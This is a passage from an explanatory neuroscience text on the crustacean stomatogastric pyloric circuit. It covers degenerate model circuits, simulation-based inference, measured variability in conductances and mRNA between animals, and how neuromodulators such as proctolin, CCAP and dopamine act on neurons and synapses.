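In every pyloric circuit, feedback from LP either slowed the pacemaker or left its period unchanged. As a result, no pyloric circuit had a period shorter than about 1.46 seconds, although the lobsters' accepted range extends down to 0.95 seconds. The database therefore covers only the slower part of the natural range.

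Other synapses tended toward certain strengths but had no firm limits. In the pyloric circuits, the fast synapse from the kernel to LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak. The slow synapse from the kernel to PY and the synapse from PY back to LP both tended to be strong, while the fast synapse from the kernel to PY was equally likely to have any of its six strengths. Recordings had already suggested most of this pattern. The modellers did not build these tendencies into the search, so the agreement is some evidence that the reduced circuit works in the same way as the real one.

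### What the search left out

Prinz and her colleagues described their circuits as "semi-realistic", and the simplifications limit what the database can show. The model leaves out VD and IC and reduces each cell to a single point. It also combines AB and PD, so it cannot show what happens when they differ or when the coupling between them changes.

The grid is also coarse: neighbouring synapse strengths mostly differ by about threefold, and the search does not show what happens between them. It varied channels only by swapping whole neurons, so it could not show how one channel in LP trades off against one synapse.

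Some model pyloric circuits had synapses of zero strength, but those synapses may keep the rhythm regular in real circuits. The model neurons all fire regularly when isolated, while some real neurons may not. Earlier modelling showed that if one cell in a circuit receives no input from the others, the circuit can produce a regular rhythm only when none of its cells is chaotic.

Finally, the modellers tested each circuit under only one condition. A crab's circuit has to keep working as temperature and neuromodulator levels change, and many of the 452,516 model circuits might not. Prinz and her colleagues pointed out that requiring the circuits to work under neuromodulators could narrow the set. Alonso and Marder later added temperature to the model in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) and found sets of conductances that keep the rhythm going over a range of temperatures.

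The main result, that very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, holds despite these limits. But the limits make it harder to say how many such circuits exist or how many an animal could use, and some physiologists argue that real circuits are much more tightly tuned.

Parameters also varied widely in a different kind of model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes small networks whose cells have no ion channels, only a smoothly changing level of activity. Even among circuits required to match one another's burst timing, seven of the fifteen parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range. The sample was too small to show how the parameters depend on one another.

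### Inferring the solutions from a recording

A finer grid would not solve these problems. The three model neurons have eight channel conductances each. Together with the seven synapses, that makes 31 parameters. Testing every combination of five values for each parameter would require 5³¹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, simulations. A grid also samples only separate points, so it cannot show whether two solutions belong to the same continuous region or to separate ones.

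Gonçalves and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, used simulation-based inference instead. They drew all 31 parameters at random from allowed ranges, simulated the circuits, measured the features of each rhythm, and trained a neural network on these pairs of parameters and features. Given a rhythm's features, the trained network returns a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior, which is high where the parameters are likely to produce that rhythm.

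The group simulated 18.5 million circuits and trained the network on the 174,000 (under 1%) in which all three cells burst. They summarized each circuit's activity with the fifteen features from 2004, plus three that ruled out abnormally long high-voltage plateaus. The target was a recording from a crab ganglion after experimenters had cut its modulatory inputs. The posterior was broad for many channels and synapses, in agreement with the 2004 search.

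The researchers then picked two very different sets of parameters from the posterior that both produced a rhythm close to the recording. To see whether the two were connected, they looked for a path between them that stayed in regions of high probability, by minimizing

L = ∫₀¹ −log p(γ(s) | x) · |γ′(s)| ds

Here x is the features of the recording, p is the posterior, and γ(s) is the point a fraction s of the way along the path from one circuit to the other. L grows when the path crosses improbable regions, and |γ′(s)| weights each stretch of the path by its length. Along the path the search found, the rhythm stayed nearly the same while the conductances changed substantially.

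The researchers also moved at right angles to the path, in the direction in which the probability fell fastest. A step only 1/27 as long as the path was enough to destroy the rhythm. A circuit's parameters can therefore change a lot in one direction but very little in another without destroying the rhythm. Goldman and colleagues had found the same for single neurons.

### Why a wide range does not mean loose tuning

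Each parameter can vary widely, but the values that produce a pyloric rhythm depend on one another. Many parameters in the posterior had wide ranges and weak correlations with one another. Yet when Gonçalves and colleagues drew each parameter independently from its own range in the posterior, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

The toy cell with three conductances shows how this can happen. It rests at −50 mV whenever g₁ = 0.5g₂ + 2.5g₃. Suppose that g₂ and g₃ vary independently over the same range and g₁ follows this rule. The correlation between g₁ and g₂ is then

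0.5 / √(0.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.2

which looks like almost no relationship. But in a cell where g₃ is fixed, g₁ and g₂ have a correlation of exactly 1, and every value of g₂ allows only one value of g₁. The weak correlation appears only because g₃ differs from cell to cell. With 31 parameters instead of three, many more of them can hide the relationship between any two.

Gonçalves and colleagues therefore took 500 circuits from the posterior, held all but two parameters fixed in each, and found which values of the other two kept the rhythm. The allowed values fell within narrow ranges and were often strongly correlated. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to these methods, recommends the same kind of check, because a parameter can vary widely across the posterior and still need tuning.

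The correlations were strongest between channels of the same neuron and mostly weak between different neurons. In all three cells, a larger A current was correlated with a larger H current. Experimenters had seen this in PD and LP neurons, where raising the A current led to a compensating rise in the H current. The H current of a receiving cell could also compensate for the strength of its synaptic input, as dynamic-clamp experiments had found.

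These results depend on how well the neural network learned the posterior. One path between two circuits does not show that all solutions form a single connected region, and the researchers note that it is hard to rule out an isolated region that the method missed. They also warn that the method becomes difficult with more than about 30 parameters, and this model already has about that many.

Later methods need far fewer simulations. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) describes a method that uses each round of simulations to choose better parameters for the next. After nine rounds and about 200,000 simulations, 81 per cent of the circuits it proposed were valid, meaning that their rhythm had measurable features. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports about 99 per cent valid circuits with fewer than 50,000 simulations.

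Those percentages measure how reliably a method finds working circuits, not how much of their variety it finds, so a method that returned the same working circuit every time would score 100 per cent. The 2025 guide makes a similar point about checking a posterior only by simulating samples from it, and recommends further tests of whether the posterior has the right width. Width is the important property for studying degeneracy, because a posterior that is too narrow would make the circuit look more tightly tuned than it is.

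### Stiff and soft combinations

The difference between moving along the path and moving off it has a simple mathematical form near any single good circuit. Let F measure how closely the circuit matches its target rhythm. Near the best match, F falls roughly as

F = F_max − ½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …)

where each x is the distance moved along one particular combination of parameters, and λ gives the sensitivity to that combination. For a fixed loss of performance, the distance a circuit can move is proportional to 1/√λ.

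Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated these sensitivities for a three-cell model of the STG with 20 channel parameters, using the period and duty cycles as the target. The values of λ spanned a factor of about 10¹⁰. The change that produces a given effect on the rhythm scales as 1/√λ, so some combinations of channels can change about 100,000 times as much as others for the same effect.

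Bauer and colleagues argue that variation between animals is therefore not evidence against optimization. If evolution or development keeps a circuit close to its best performance and nothing else constrains the circuit, the soft combinations should vary widely. This calculation applies only to small changes around one optimum, so it does not show how far apart two solutions can be. Soft combinations also usually mix several channels, so a cell with many of them may still be harmed by losing a single channel.

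### Channels against synapses

Neuroscientists often assume that learning and other changes in a circuit work mainly through synapses. The 2004 search had already found that circuits with the same synapses and different neurons could behave very differently, but it did not systematically compare changes to synapses with changes to neurons. Fournier and colleagues made that comparison using 100 versions of the pyloric model. They added a neuromodulatory current to each cell, so each version had nine channel conductances per neuron, 27 in all, and seven synapses.

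A genetic algorithm found the 100 circuits. It started from random sets of conductances, kept those that produced the best rhythms, and combined and altered them over many generations. It selected for a period of one second and realistic burst lengths and delays. All 100 circuits had a normal rhythm, but their conductances varied many-fold.

The group multiplied each conductance by its own random factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. At δ = 0.5, each conductance ended up between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value, and at δ = 1, between zero and twice that value. For each circuit and each value of δ, they made 1,000 versions with only the channel conductances changed and another 1,000 with only the synaptic conductances changed. A classifier trained on 1,200 hand-labelled traces then identified which versions were still pyloric.

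In all 100 circuits, the rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the channels. The circuits' conductances differed widely, so this result does not depend on one particular set of values.

The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because it changes 27 channel conductances at a time but only seven synapses. For the same δ, the channel changes move a circuit about twice as far from its starting point (√27/√7 ≈ 2, in relative changes), so some of the difference could come from the number of parameters. Fournier and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis of two of the circuits, in which they changed two conductances at a time and measured how much of the area within the δ = 1 limits remained pyloric.

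| Circuit | Sodium and Kd in PD | Sodium and Kd in LP | Sodium and Kd in PY | Three pairs of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 50% | 49% | 62%, 87% and 94% |
| B | 61% | 55% | 52% | 88%, 87% and 83% |

The synapses were again safer to change, which suggests that the number of parameters is not the whole explanation. But sodium and Kd are the two largest conductances in these cells and control their spikes, so they may be more sensitive than other pairs of channels.

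The type of synapse also matters. The inhibitory synapses in this circuit saturate, because strengthening them can only pull the cell's voltage closer to the reversal potential. Excitatory synapses can switch on further inward currents as they push the voltage up, so a circuit with mostly excitatory connections might be more sensitive to their strength. The researchers expect their result to hold in other rhythmic circuits, while the eLife editors recommend testing it in different kinds of network.

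The 100 circuits also differed in how much change they tolerated. Circuit B stayed pyloric across almost the whole tested area for the synapse pairs, while circuit A lost its rhythm more easily when one pair of synapses changed. Both had produced a normal rhythm before the test, so recordings of that rhythm alone would not have been enough to tell which was more fragile.

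## What varies between real animals

Very different conductances can produce a pyloric rhythm in model circuits, but this does not show that individual crabs or lobsters differ as much. In *Models wagging the dog* (2007), Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues raised this objection and asked whether nervous systems follow a fixed blueprint with tightly controlled parameters or let the parameters vary widely between individuals. Partly because of experiments on living lobsters, they doubted that a database of models could settle the question, and they concluded that it was still open.

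### Blocking one current in every lobster

Szűcs and Selverston had reported most of these experiments a year earlier in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*. Suppose the A current in the PD neuron is strong in one lobster and weak in another, and other conductances compensate so that both cells burst normally. A drug that blocks the A current removes a different amount of current from each cell, and the compensating conductances no longer balance. The two cells should then behave differently. If every cell changes in the same way, the cells were probably similar to begin with.

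The experimenters applied three drugs, one at a time, to the ganglia of spiny lobsters (*Panulirus interruptus*).

| Drug | What it blocks | Average effect ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-aminopyridine | A current | burst frequency rises by 52.6 ± 10.8% |
| Picrotoxin | glutamate synapses | phase of LP relative to PD falls by 25 ± 13% |
| Atropine | acetylcholine synapses | phase of LP relative to PD rises by 48 ± 24% |

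The rhythm stayed regular under each drug. A PD neuron normally fires faster and faster during its burst. Without the A current, it started each burst firing fast and then slowed down, as an LP neuron normally does. Szűcs and Selverston calculated eleven measures of the rhythm and the bursts before and after each drug. Many of the averages changed, but the spread between animals did not increase significantly for any measure. They concluded that the properties of each cell type are tightly regulated.

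These results are weaker evidence than they look. The main comparison for 4-aminopyridine used PD neurons from 12 experiments. With two groups of 12, a standard test shows a difference in spread at the 5 per cent level only when one standard deviation is at least about 1.9 times the other, so a moderate increase would have gone unnoticed. The responses to the two drugs that block synapses also varied, with the standard deviation of the phase change about half the average change.

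Modellers have since tried a similar test on simulated pyloric circuits, keeping only those that performed correctly during simulated application of 4-aminopyridine or dopamine. The remaining circuits still differed widely in some of their cellular and synaptic parameters, so animals could respond alike to a drug without having similar circuits.

### Channels and messenger RNA in single cells

A more direct test is to measure the conductances with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that holds a cell at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. Szűcs and Selverston cited several such studies of STG neurons in which the standard deviation of a conductance was less than 30% of its mean, but they also acknowledged reports of three- to fourfold variation.

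Reports that conductances vary little between animals and reports that they vary severalfold disagree less than they seem to. If a conductance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 times its mean, about 95 per cent of animals fall between 0.4 and 1.6 times the mean, which is a fourfold range. Part of the disagreement is over whether to call that spread small.

In voltage-clamp measurements, an electrode in the cell body controls the voltage poorly in the neuron's distant branches, and the drugs that isolate one current may leave some of another. Because of these errors, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Eve Marder in 2006 also counted the messenger RNA copies for potassium channels in single identified crab neurons and compared the counts with the conductances. Messenger RNA levels varied two- to fourfold between crabs and correlated with the conductances, although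 the two methods have different sources of error.

The two PD neurons of a single crab were much more alike, in both messenger RNA and conductance, than PD neurons from different crabs. This is good evidence that crabs really differ, because if the variation came from random measurement error, two neurons from one crab would differ as much as two from different crabs. It does not rule out errors that affect a whole preparation, such as damage during dissection.

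Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, studied the cardiac ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*, in which four small pacemaker cells and five large motor neurons burst together to drive the heartbeat. They measured messenger RNA for eight channel genes in the large cells and found that levels varied three- to ninefold. Cells from one animal were no more alike than cells from different animals, so this comparison could not provide the support it had given the PD result. The researchers did not know why the two ganglia differ.

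The ranking of channels by messenger RNA was more stable than the absolute amounts. The sodium channel had the most in every cell where it was measured, and a potassium channel called shaw had the least in 84 per cent. The ratio of sodium channel to shaw messenger RNA still ranged from 9 to 56.

Tobin and colleagues also found correlations in 15 of the 28 possible pairs of channels, all of them positive. The strongest, between a calcium channel and a potassium channel, had an R² of 0.83. A correlation this strong limits how much of the variation can be random error. If R_x and R_y are the fractions of the variance in two measurements that reflect real differences between cells, and the errors in the two are independent, then

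R²(measured) = R²(true) × R_x × R_y

The true R² cannot exceed 1, so real differences must account for at least about 83 per cent of the variance in each of these two channels.

Errors that affect every channel at once are a more serious problem. If the chemical procedure recovers less messenger RNA from some cells than from others, those cells will have low counts for every channel, producing positive correlations that do not exist in the animal. To guard against this, the researchers scaled each cell's counts by its level of 18S ribosomal RNA, which indicates how much material they had recovered. They accepted only the channel pairs whose correlations were significant both with and without the scaling, which excluded one pair.

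Messenger RNA for the H channel was also five times higher, on average, in cells collected in August than in those collected in November of the following year. The researchers suggest temperature or mating cycles as possible causes, but they had only one batch from each month, so they could not separate the effect of season from other differences between batches. Pooling animals from different months could make a seasonal change look like a fixed difference between individuals.

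In STG neurons, too, the known correlations between channels are positive, which may help explain why the lobsters responded so uniformly to 4-aminopyridine. The toy cell rests at −50 mV when its conductances (g₁, g₂, g₃) are (3, 1, 1), (6, 2, 2) or (3, 6, 0). Blocking g₁ moves the first two cells to +10 mV, because their other two conductances are in the same ratio, and moves the third to −30 mV. Blocking a channel can therefore reveal differences in the ratios between conductances while missing differences in their overall scale. Real correlations are looser than a fixed ratio, so they would hide only part of the variation.

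### The rhythm and its inputs in 69 crabs

In 2009 Jean-Marc Goaillard, Adam Taylor, David Schulz and Eve Marder measured several properties in each crab and compared them with that crab's rhythm.

The pyloric rhythm was recorded for 137 cycles, about two minutes, in each of 69 crabs. Across crabs, the period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 18.8 per cent. Within a single crab, the coefficient of variation from cycle to cycle averaged only 1.5 per cent. The delay to the start and end of each burst grew in proportion to the period, so the phases were about the same in fast and slow crabs. The most variable phase, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 0.05 of a cycle.

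Next they measured the inhibition that LP receives from the pacemaker kernel. They held LP at a series of voltages while the kernel kept bursting, and plotted synaptic current against voltage at each point in the cycle. The slope of each line is the total synaptic conductance, and the voltage where the current is zero is the reversal potential of the two inputs combined.

The glutamate input from AB reverses at about −70 mV and the acetylcholine input from PD at about −90 mV, so their combined reversal potential depends on how much each contributes. The average total conductance was 154 nS and the average reversal potential was −77.5 mV. This is 7.5 mV below AB's reversal potential, out of a 20 mV difference between the two inputs, so PD contributes 7.5/20 of the total, or about 58 nS, and AB about 96 nS. The reported averages, from fits to each crab's data, were 57 nS for PD and 97 nS for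 AB.

In 15 crabs they also measured the modulator-activated inward current (I_MI), which several neuromodulators switch on in STG neurons. They blocked the synapses and several other currents, puffed the peptide CCAP onto the cell, and took the difference between the currents with and without CCAP.

| Quantity | Crabs | Mean ± standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyloric period | 69 | 0.90 ± 0.17 s | 18.8% |
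| Total conductance, kernel to LP | 22 | 154 ± 29 nS | 18.9% |
| AB to LP | 22 | 97 ± 32 nS | 32.5% |
| PD to LP | 22 | 57 ± 23 nS | 40.5% |
| Peak I_MI in LP | 15 | 3.19 ± 1.23 nA | 38.6% |

Peak I_MI varied almost sixfold across the crabs. All of them had a normal rhythm, so the circuit can work despite differences of this size in these three properties.

The total inhibition varied less than either of its parts, because crabs with a strong AB input tended to have a weak PD input (r = −0.46). Goaillard and colleagues suggest that the animal may regulate the two synapses together to keep the total roughly constant. But the method itself could produce part of this correlation. With a total of 154 nS, an error of 1 mV in the combined reversal potential shifts about 7.7 nS of estimated conductance from one input to the other. The main results held when the group repeated the analysis with other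 assumed reversal potentials, but that check does not remove this kind of error.

### Why LP fires late in some crabs

The start of the LP burst varied from crab to crab, and several of the measured properties were correlated with it. The intervals in the last column, calculated with a standard approximation (Fisher's transformation), show how uncertain each correlation is with such small samples.

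| Correlation | r | Crabs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD synapse and LP starting phase | 0.77 | 22 | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| AB synapse and LP starting phase | −0.45 | 22 | −0.73 to −0.04 |
| I_MI and LP starting phase | 0.75 | 15 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| PD synapse and I_MI | 0.56 | 15 | 0.07 to 0.83 |

The first correlation fits earlier experiments, in which LP started later in the cycle when the PD synapse was stronger. PD's inhibition fades slowly, so a stronger synapse keeps LP silent for longer. A study of spiny lobsters found the opposite correlation, possibly because of the difference in species or method.

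The third correlation is surprising because I_MI is an inward current, which should make LP more excitable and let it fire earlier, yet the crabs with the largest I_MI fired latest. The group's explanation is that crabs with a larger I_MI also have stronger PD synapses, which delay LP more than I_MI advances it.

The correlations themselves do not fit this account well. If I_MI brings LP forward, then among crabs with equally strong PD synapses those with more I_MI should fire earlier, so the correlation between I_MI and phase should turn negative once the synapse is held constant. The usual formula for such a partial correlation gives

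(0.75 − 0.77 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.56²)) ≈ 0.6

which is still clearly positive. The calculation is rough, since the coefficients come from samples of different sizes, and error in the synapse measurements would push the result upwards. But it suggests that some third property, which differs between crabs and delays LP, is missing from the explanation.

Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, described the shape of the synaptic input to the LP neuron with several parameters. They then used the dynamic clamp to give LP artificial inputs and changed these parameters to test which ones affected when LP started to fire. The parameters with the most influence varied least between crabs, while those that correlated with phase and period across crabs had little influence. Animals seem to tightly control the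 few features that set the timing, while other features vary with the phase and frequency of the rhythm.

The 2009 study also compared the rhythm with messenger RNA levels in 11 crabs. In LP, messenger RNA levels for the H and A channels correlated with the delay in seconds before LP fired (r = 0.77 and 0.68), but not with its phase (r = 0.32 and 0.23). The synapses and I_MI, by contrast, correlated with phase. The group speculated that separate regulatory systems might control delay and phase.

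In the PD neurons, messenger RNA for the A channel correlated with the pyloric period, which makes sense because the A current delays the start of a burst. The cells came from only eight crabs, five of which provided two PD neurons each. Treating two cells from one crab as independent would have overstated the sample size, so the researchers used one cell per crab and repeated the test for all 2⁵ = 32 possible selections. The A-channel correlation was significant in every selection, with r between 0.82 and 0.96, while the H-channel correlation was significant in only a quarter of them.

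The group tested each of its many correlations at the 5 per cent significance level, so a few of the weaker ones could be due to chance. Tobin and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.14 per cent to allow for their 28 comparisons.

Normal firing may also not require the channel correlations that messenger RNA measurements revealed in LP neurons. In *How Multiple Conductances Determine Electrophysiological Properties in a Multicompartment Model*, Taylor, Goaillard and Marder (2009) built about 600,000 versions of a detailed LP model. The roughly 1,300 versions that behaved like the real neuron did not show these correlations.

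### The measured range and the range in the models

Real animals vary much less than the working circuits that Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found in their database. Szűcs and Selverston pointed out that no measured variation approached the all-or-none differences in the database, where a conductance could be zero in one circuit and substantial in another. They are right about the extremes, but measurements do support severalfold variation in some channels and synapses, and in the messenger RNA for several channels. The measurements do not show that crabs occupy most of the range of working circuits.

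Experimenters have also measured only part of the circuit. The 2009 study covered two of the seven synapses in the reduced pyloric model, both of them onto LP. None of these studies measured all the conductances of even one neuron in one animal. The single-cell method of Tobin and colleagues could count at most six channel genes per cell, so they needed three separate batches of cells to compare eight. Researchers therefore cannot put one crab's measurements into a model and check whether that crab's combination of conductances produces its rhythm.

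A property may vary between animals because it matters little and can drift freely, or because it matters but another property compensates for it. Goaillard and his co-workers described both possibilities and used the correlations as evidence for the second. For synapses, modelling by Fournier and colleagues makes the first more plausible than it seemed in 2009, because their simulated rhythms tolerated large changes in synaptic strength.

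*Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* (Nowotny, Levi and Selverston, 2008), one of the critics' own studies, found that LP neurons vary more when isolated from the circuit than when they are part of it. The kernel inhibits LP in every cycle, which probably forces cells with different properties into a similar pattern. However, the isolated neurons' responses to perturbations were apparently more consistent than their spontaneous activity. This fits with Szűcs and Selverston's finding that LP neurons isolated with both synapse-blocking drugs burst irregularly but had similar average behaviour in five lobsters. How much isolated neurons appear to differ therefore depends on what the experimenter measures.

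All the crabs in the 2009 study were wild, caught by fishermen in the Atlantic. They had found food, grown and moulted for years, so their nervous systems worked well enough under natural conditions, and they probably varied about as much as the natural population does. But they differed in genes, age, diet and recent experience, and the study cannot separate the effects of these factors. Work on mice suggests that genes are not the only cause of variation, since neurons of the same type vary by similar amounts even in genetically identical animals.

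Some of the variation between animals may be temporary. Szűcs and Selverston cited evidence that the potassium currents of IC and LP neurons depend on the cell's recent activity, and argued that part of the reported variation reflects each animal's recent history. Each experiment measures an animal once, after dissection, and counting messenger RNA usually destroys the cell, so the data can't show whether a crab with a large A current had a smaller one a month earlier.

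## What a neuromodulator does to neurons and synapses

Neuromodulators can change the conductances of a crab's neurons within seconds. A projection neuron or a gland releases the neuromodulator, which binds to receptors on certain cells and alters channels or synapses in those cells. This shifts the timing of the neurons' bursts.

### From release to receptor

Many of the projection neurons that supply the STG are spontaneously active, according to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, so when the input nerve is intact, several modulators already act on the ganglion before an experimenter adds any.

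Experimenters can also trigger the release themselves. Exciting MCN1 and CPN2 to start the gastric mill rhythm, as in *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents*, releases the peptide CabTRP Ia, which switches LG from silence to bursting.

Most peptides act through G-protein-coupled receptors, which are not themselves channels. When a peptide binds to one, it starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell whose products alter channels elsewhere in the membrane. Because of these extra steps, the effect starts more slowly than that of a fast transmitter.

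### The current that proctolin switches on

Proctolin, a peptide of five amino acids, makes the LP and IC neurons fire long bursts at high frequency. In 1992, *Proctolin activates an inward current whose voltage dependence is modified* traced this to an inward current, carried at least partly by sodium ions, which is strongest near the voltage at which the cell starts to spike. This is I_MI, the modulator-activated inward current. In the notation of the membrane equation,

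I_MI = ḡ_MI × m(V) × (V − E_MI)

m(V) = 1 / (1 + exp((V_½ − V)/k))

Here ḡ_MI is the maximal conductance, which grows with the dose of modulator until it saturates. The gate m is the fraction of channels open at voltage V. At V_½, m equals one half, and k determines how steeply m rises with voltage. The reversal potential E_MI is near 0 mV.

The table uses illustrative values (ḡ_MI = 80 nS, V_½ = −55 mV, k = 5 mV, E_MI = 0 mV). These values give a peak current of 3.2 nA, about the average that Goaillard and his co-workers measured in LP neurons in 2009.

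| Voltage (mV) | Fraction open | I_MI (nA) |
|---|---|---|
| −70 | 0.05 | −0.3 |
| −60 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| −50 | 0.73 | −2.9 |
| −45 | 0.88 | −3.2 |
| −30 | 0.99 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Inward currents are negative by convention, so the curve of current against voltage is an upside-down bell. The current is small at low voltages because the channels are closed, and small at high voltages because little driving force remains, even though the channels are open.

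The left side of the bell amplifies voltage oscillations in both directions. When the voltage rises from −60 to −50 mV, I_MI adds about 1.6 nA of inward current, which pushes the voltage up further. An ordinary leak of 100 nS would add only 1 nA of outward current over the same step, too little to cancel I_MI. When the kernel inhibits the cell and the voltage falls towards −70 mV, I_MI nearly disappears and hardly resists the inhibition.

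Without the gate, the 80 nS conductance would always be open, and the inward current would fall from 4.8 nA at −60 mV to 4.0 nA at −50 mV. The current would depolarize the cell but damp its oscillations.

Lowering the calcium outside the cell has roughly this effect on the real current, turning the bell-shaped curve into a nearly straight line. In *Voltage Dependence of a Neuromodulator-Activated Ionic Current*, Gray and Golowasch (2016) asked how calcium controls the current's voltage dependence, which they call crucial for activating the pyloric oscillation. Drugs that inhibit calmodulin, a protein that responds to calcium inside cells, reduced the voltage dependence even when outside calcium was normal. Drugs that activate calmodulin did not restore it when outside calcium was low, so calmodulin cannot be the whole mechanism.

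The equation also simplifies by assuming that the current depends only on the present voltage. The experiments in *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* raised and lowered the voltage of LP at speeds copied from real pyloric cycles. The proctolin current was larger when the voltage was rising than when it was falling, and its size during the rise depended on how fast the voltage rose. The effect of proctolin may therefore change with the speed of the rhythm.

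### Six substances and one current

More than 20 substances modulate the crab's STG. Andrew Swensen and Eve Marder expected many of them to act on several currents, as dopamine and serotonin do. In 2000 they compared six: proctolin, CabTRP Ia, three other peptides (CCAP, RPCH and TNRNFLRFamide), and pilocarpine, a drug that activates the slower type of acetylcholine receptor. They measured the current in a voltage clamp with and without each substance and plotted the difference against voltage. All six substances produced the same bell-shaped curve, and all six curves became straight in low calcium.

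Cells in the ganglion are coupled to one another, so a current measured in one might come partly from its neighbours. Swensen and Marder therefore repeated the measurements on neurons removed from the ganglion and kept alone in a dish, and the curves had the same form.

Two kinds of channel could still produce similar curves. To test this, researchers bathed LP in enough CabTRP Ia to nearly saturate its response, then puffed proctolin onto it. If proctolin opened channels of its own, the puff would have added current, but it added almost none. The reverse experiment gave the same result. This is the best evidence that the substances share one set of channels, though it comes from only three preparations in each direction and covers two of the six substances.

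The receptors, however, must differ. If one receptor detected all six substances, any cell that responded to one would respond to the rest. LP did respond to all six, but VD never responded to CCAP or RPCH. Of the isolated neurons, 13 of 51 responded to proctolin and 44 of 88 to CabTRP Ia.

The current also differs between cell types. It peaks between −50 and −40 mV in LP and near −20 mV in VD, whichever peptide activates it. Swensen and Marder suggested that the lower peak helps LP to burst, while the higher one mainly changes how fast VD spikes. They did not test this directly, but earlier dynamic-clamp work supports the idea that the peak's voltage matters. An artificial proctolin current reproduced the peptide's effects in LP and AB only when the voltage of its peak was carefully matched to each neuron.

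Because the substances share their channels, once one peptide, such as proctolin, has opened most of a cell's I_MI channels, a second can add little current. This may protect the circuit against too much modulation. Below saturation, according to *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, the currents that proctolin and CCAP produce in LP add up when both concentrations are above 10⁻⁷ M, but the combined current is smaller than the sum when at least one concentration is lower. The two peptides' effects on the strength of pyloric synapses add up until they saturate.

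### Why proctolin and CCAP produce different rhythms

Proctolin and CCAP both activate the current I_MI, but the pyloric rhythms they produce differ in several ways. Swensen and Marder (2001) attributed the differences to which neurons each peptide affects. Both affect LP and IC, but proctolin also affects PD, PY and VD.

They tested this explanation by adding the missing current. With CCAP in the bath, they used the dynamic clamp to inject an artificial I_MI into the PD and PY neurons, where CCAP does not activate the current. This made the CCAP rhythm statistically similar to the proctolin rhythm. The distribution of receptors is therefore enough to account for most of the difference between the two rhythms, even though both peptides activate the same current. Statistical similarity does not rule out smaller effects, and the experiment did not supply current to VD.

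Receptor gene expression gives a second way to check which neurons respond to a modulator. *Neuropeptide receptor transcript expression levels and magnitude* identified messenger RNA for a probable CCAP receptor in only some types of STG neuron. These were the types already known to respond to CCAP with I_MI, except for one type in which CCAP changed synaptic currents instead. A receptor's presence therefore shows that a cell can respond to a modulator, but the type of response depends on what the receptor is connected to inside the cell.

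### Several transmitters from one projection neuron

Projection neurons release mixtures of modulators, whereas experimenters usually add one at a time to the bath. A neuron generally stores fast transmitters in small vesicles at its synapses and peptides in larger vesicles away from them. Slow firing tends to release the fast transmitter alone, and faster or burst firing releases the peptides too, as *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* explains. The neuron's firing rate can therefore change the mixture as well as the amount released. Peptides also diffuse further than fast transmitters, up to millimetres, so they can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron.

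The projection neuron MCN1 contains GABA, proctolin and CabTRP Ia. Its GABA quickly excites Int1 and its CabTRP Ia slowly excites LG, so MCN1 drives both sides of the half-centre at different speeds. Another projection neuron probably releases GABA and proctolin from separate terminals, which would deliver different transmitters to different targets.

At least three types of projection neuron contain proctolin. Blitz, Christie and colleagues (1999), in *Different Proctolin Neurons Elicit Distinct Motor Patterns from a Multifunctional Neuronal Network*, stimulated them separately and obtained distinct motor patterns. One obvious reason is that the neurons differ in the other transmitters they release. Knowing that a neuron releases proctolin is therefore not enough to predict its effect on the circuit.

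Two modulators that open the same channel in the same cell can have different effects if they act at different times. When LG fires, it inhibits MCN1's terminals, so MCN1 releases its peptide mainly while LG is silent. CCAP reaches LG as a hormone and stays at a steady level throughout the cycle. *Convergent neuromodulation onto a network neuron* (2016) modeled LG with an I_MI from each source. The two currents mainly controlled the lengths of opposite phases of the chewing cycle. The MCN1 current had an effect similar to that of the synapse from Int1 to LG, and the CCAP current had an effect similar to that of the synapse from LG to Int1.

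### Dopamine

Dopamine has much broader effects than the peptides. In the pyloric circuit it alters the A current, the H current, a delayed potassium current and a calcium-activated inward current, as Sharples, Koblinger and colleagues (2014) summarize in *Dopamine*. It also changes the strength of both graded and spike-driven synapses, and the place in the axon where spikes start. Some of these changes oppose each other within a single neuron, which may keep dopamine from changing the cell's activity too much.

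A neuromodulator can also have opposite effects on neurons that normally fire together. Marder and Judith Eisen showed this in 1984 in the pacemaker kernel of the spiny lobster. Electrical coupling between the AB and PD neurons obscures their separate responses, so Marder and Eisen killed one type of cell and applied dopamine to the other. Dopamine excited the isolated AB neuron and inhibited the isolated PD neurons.

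The kernel's inhibition of its followers depends on both cells, so dopamine should change the balance between fast and slow inhibition. The average crab values for LP, 97 nS from AB and 57 nS from PD, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. With the decay times that modellers use, the inhibition t milliseconds after the kernel falls silent is

97 e^(−t/40) + 57 e^(−t/100)

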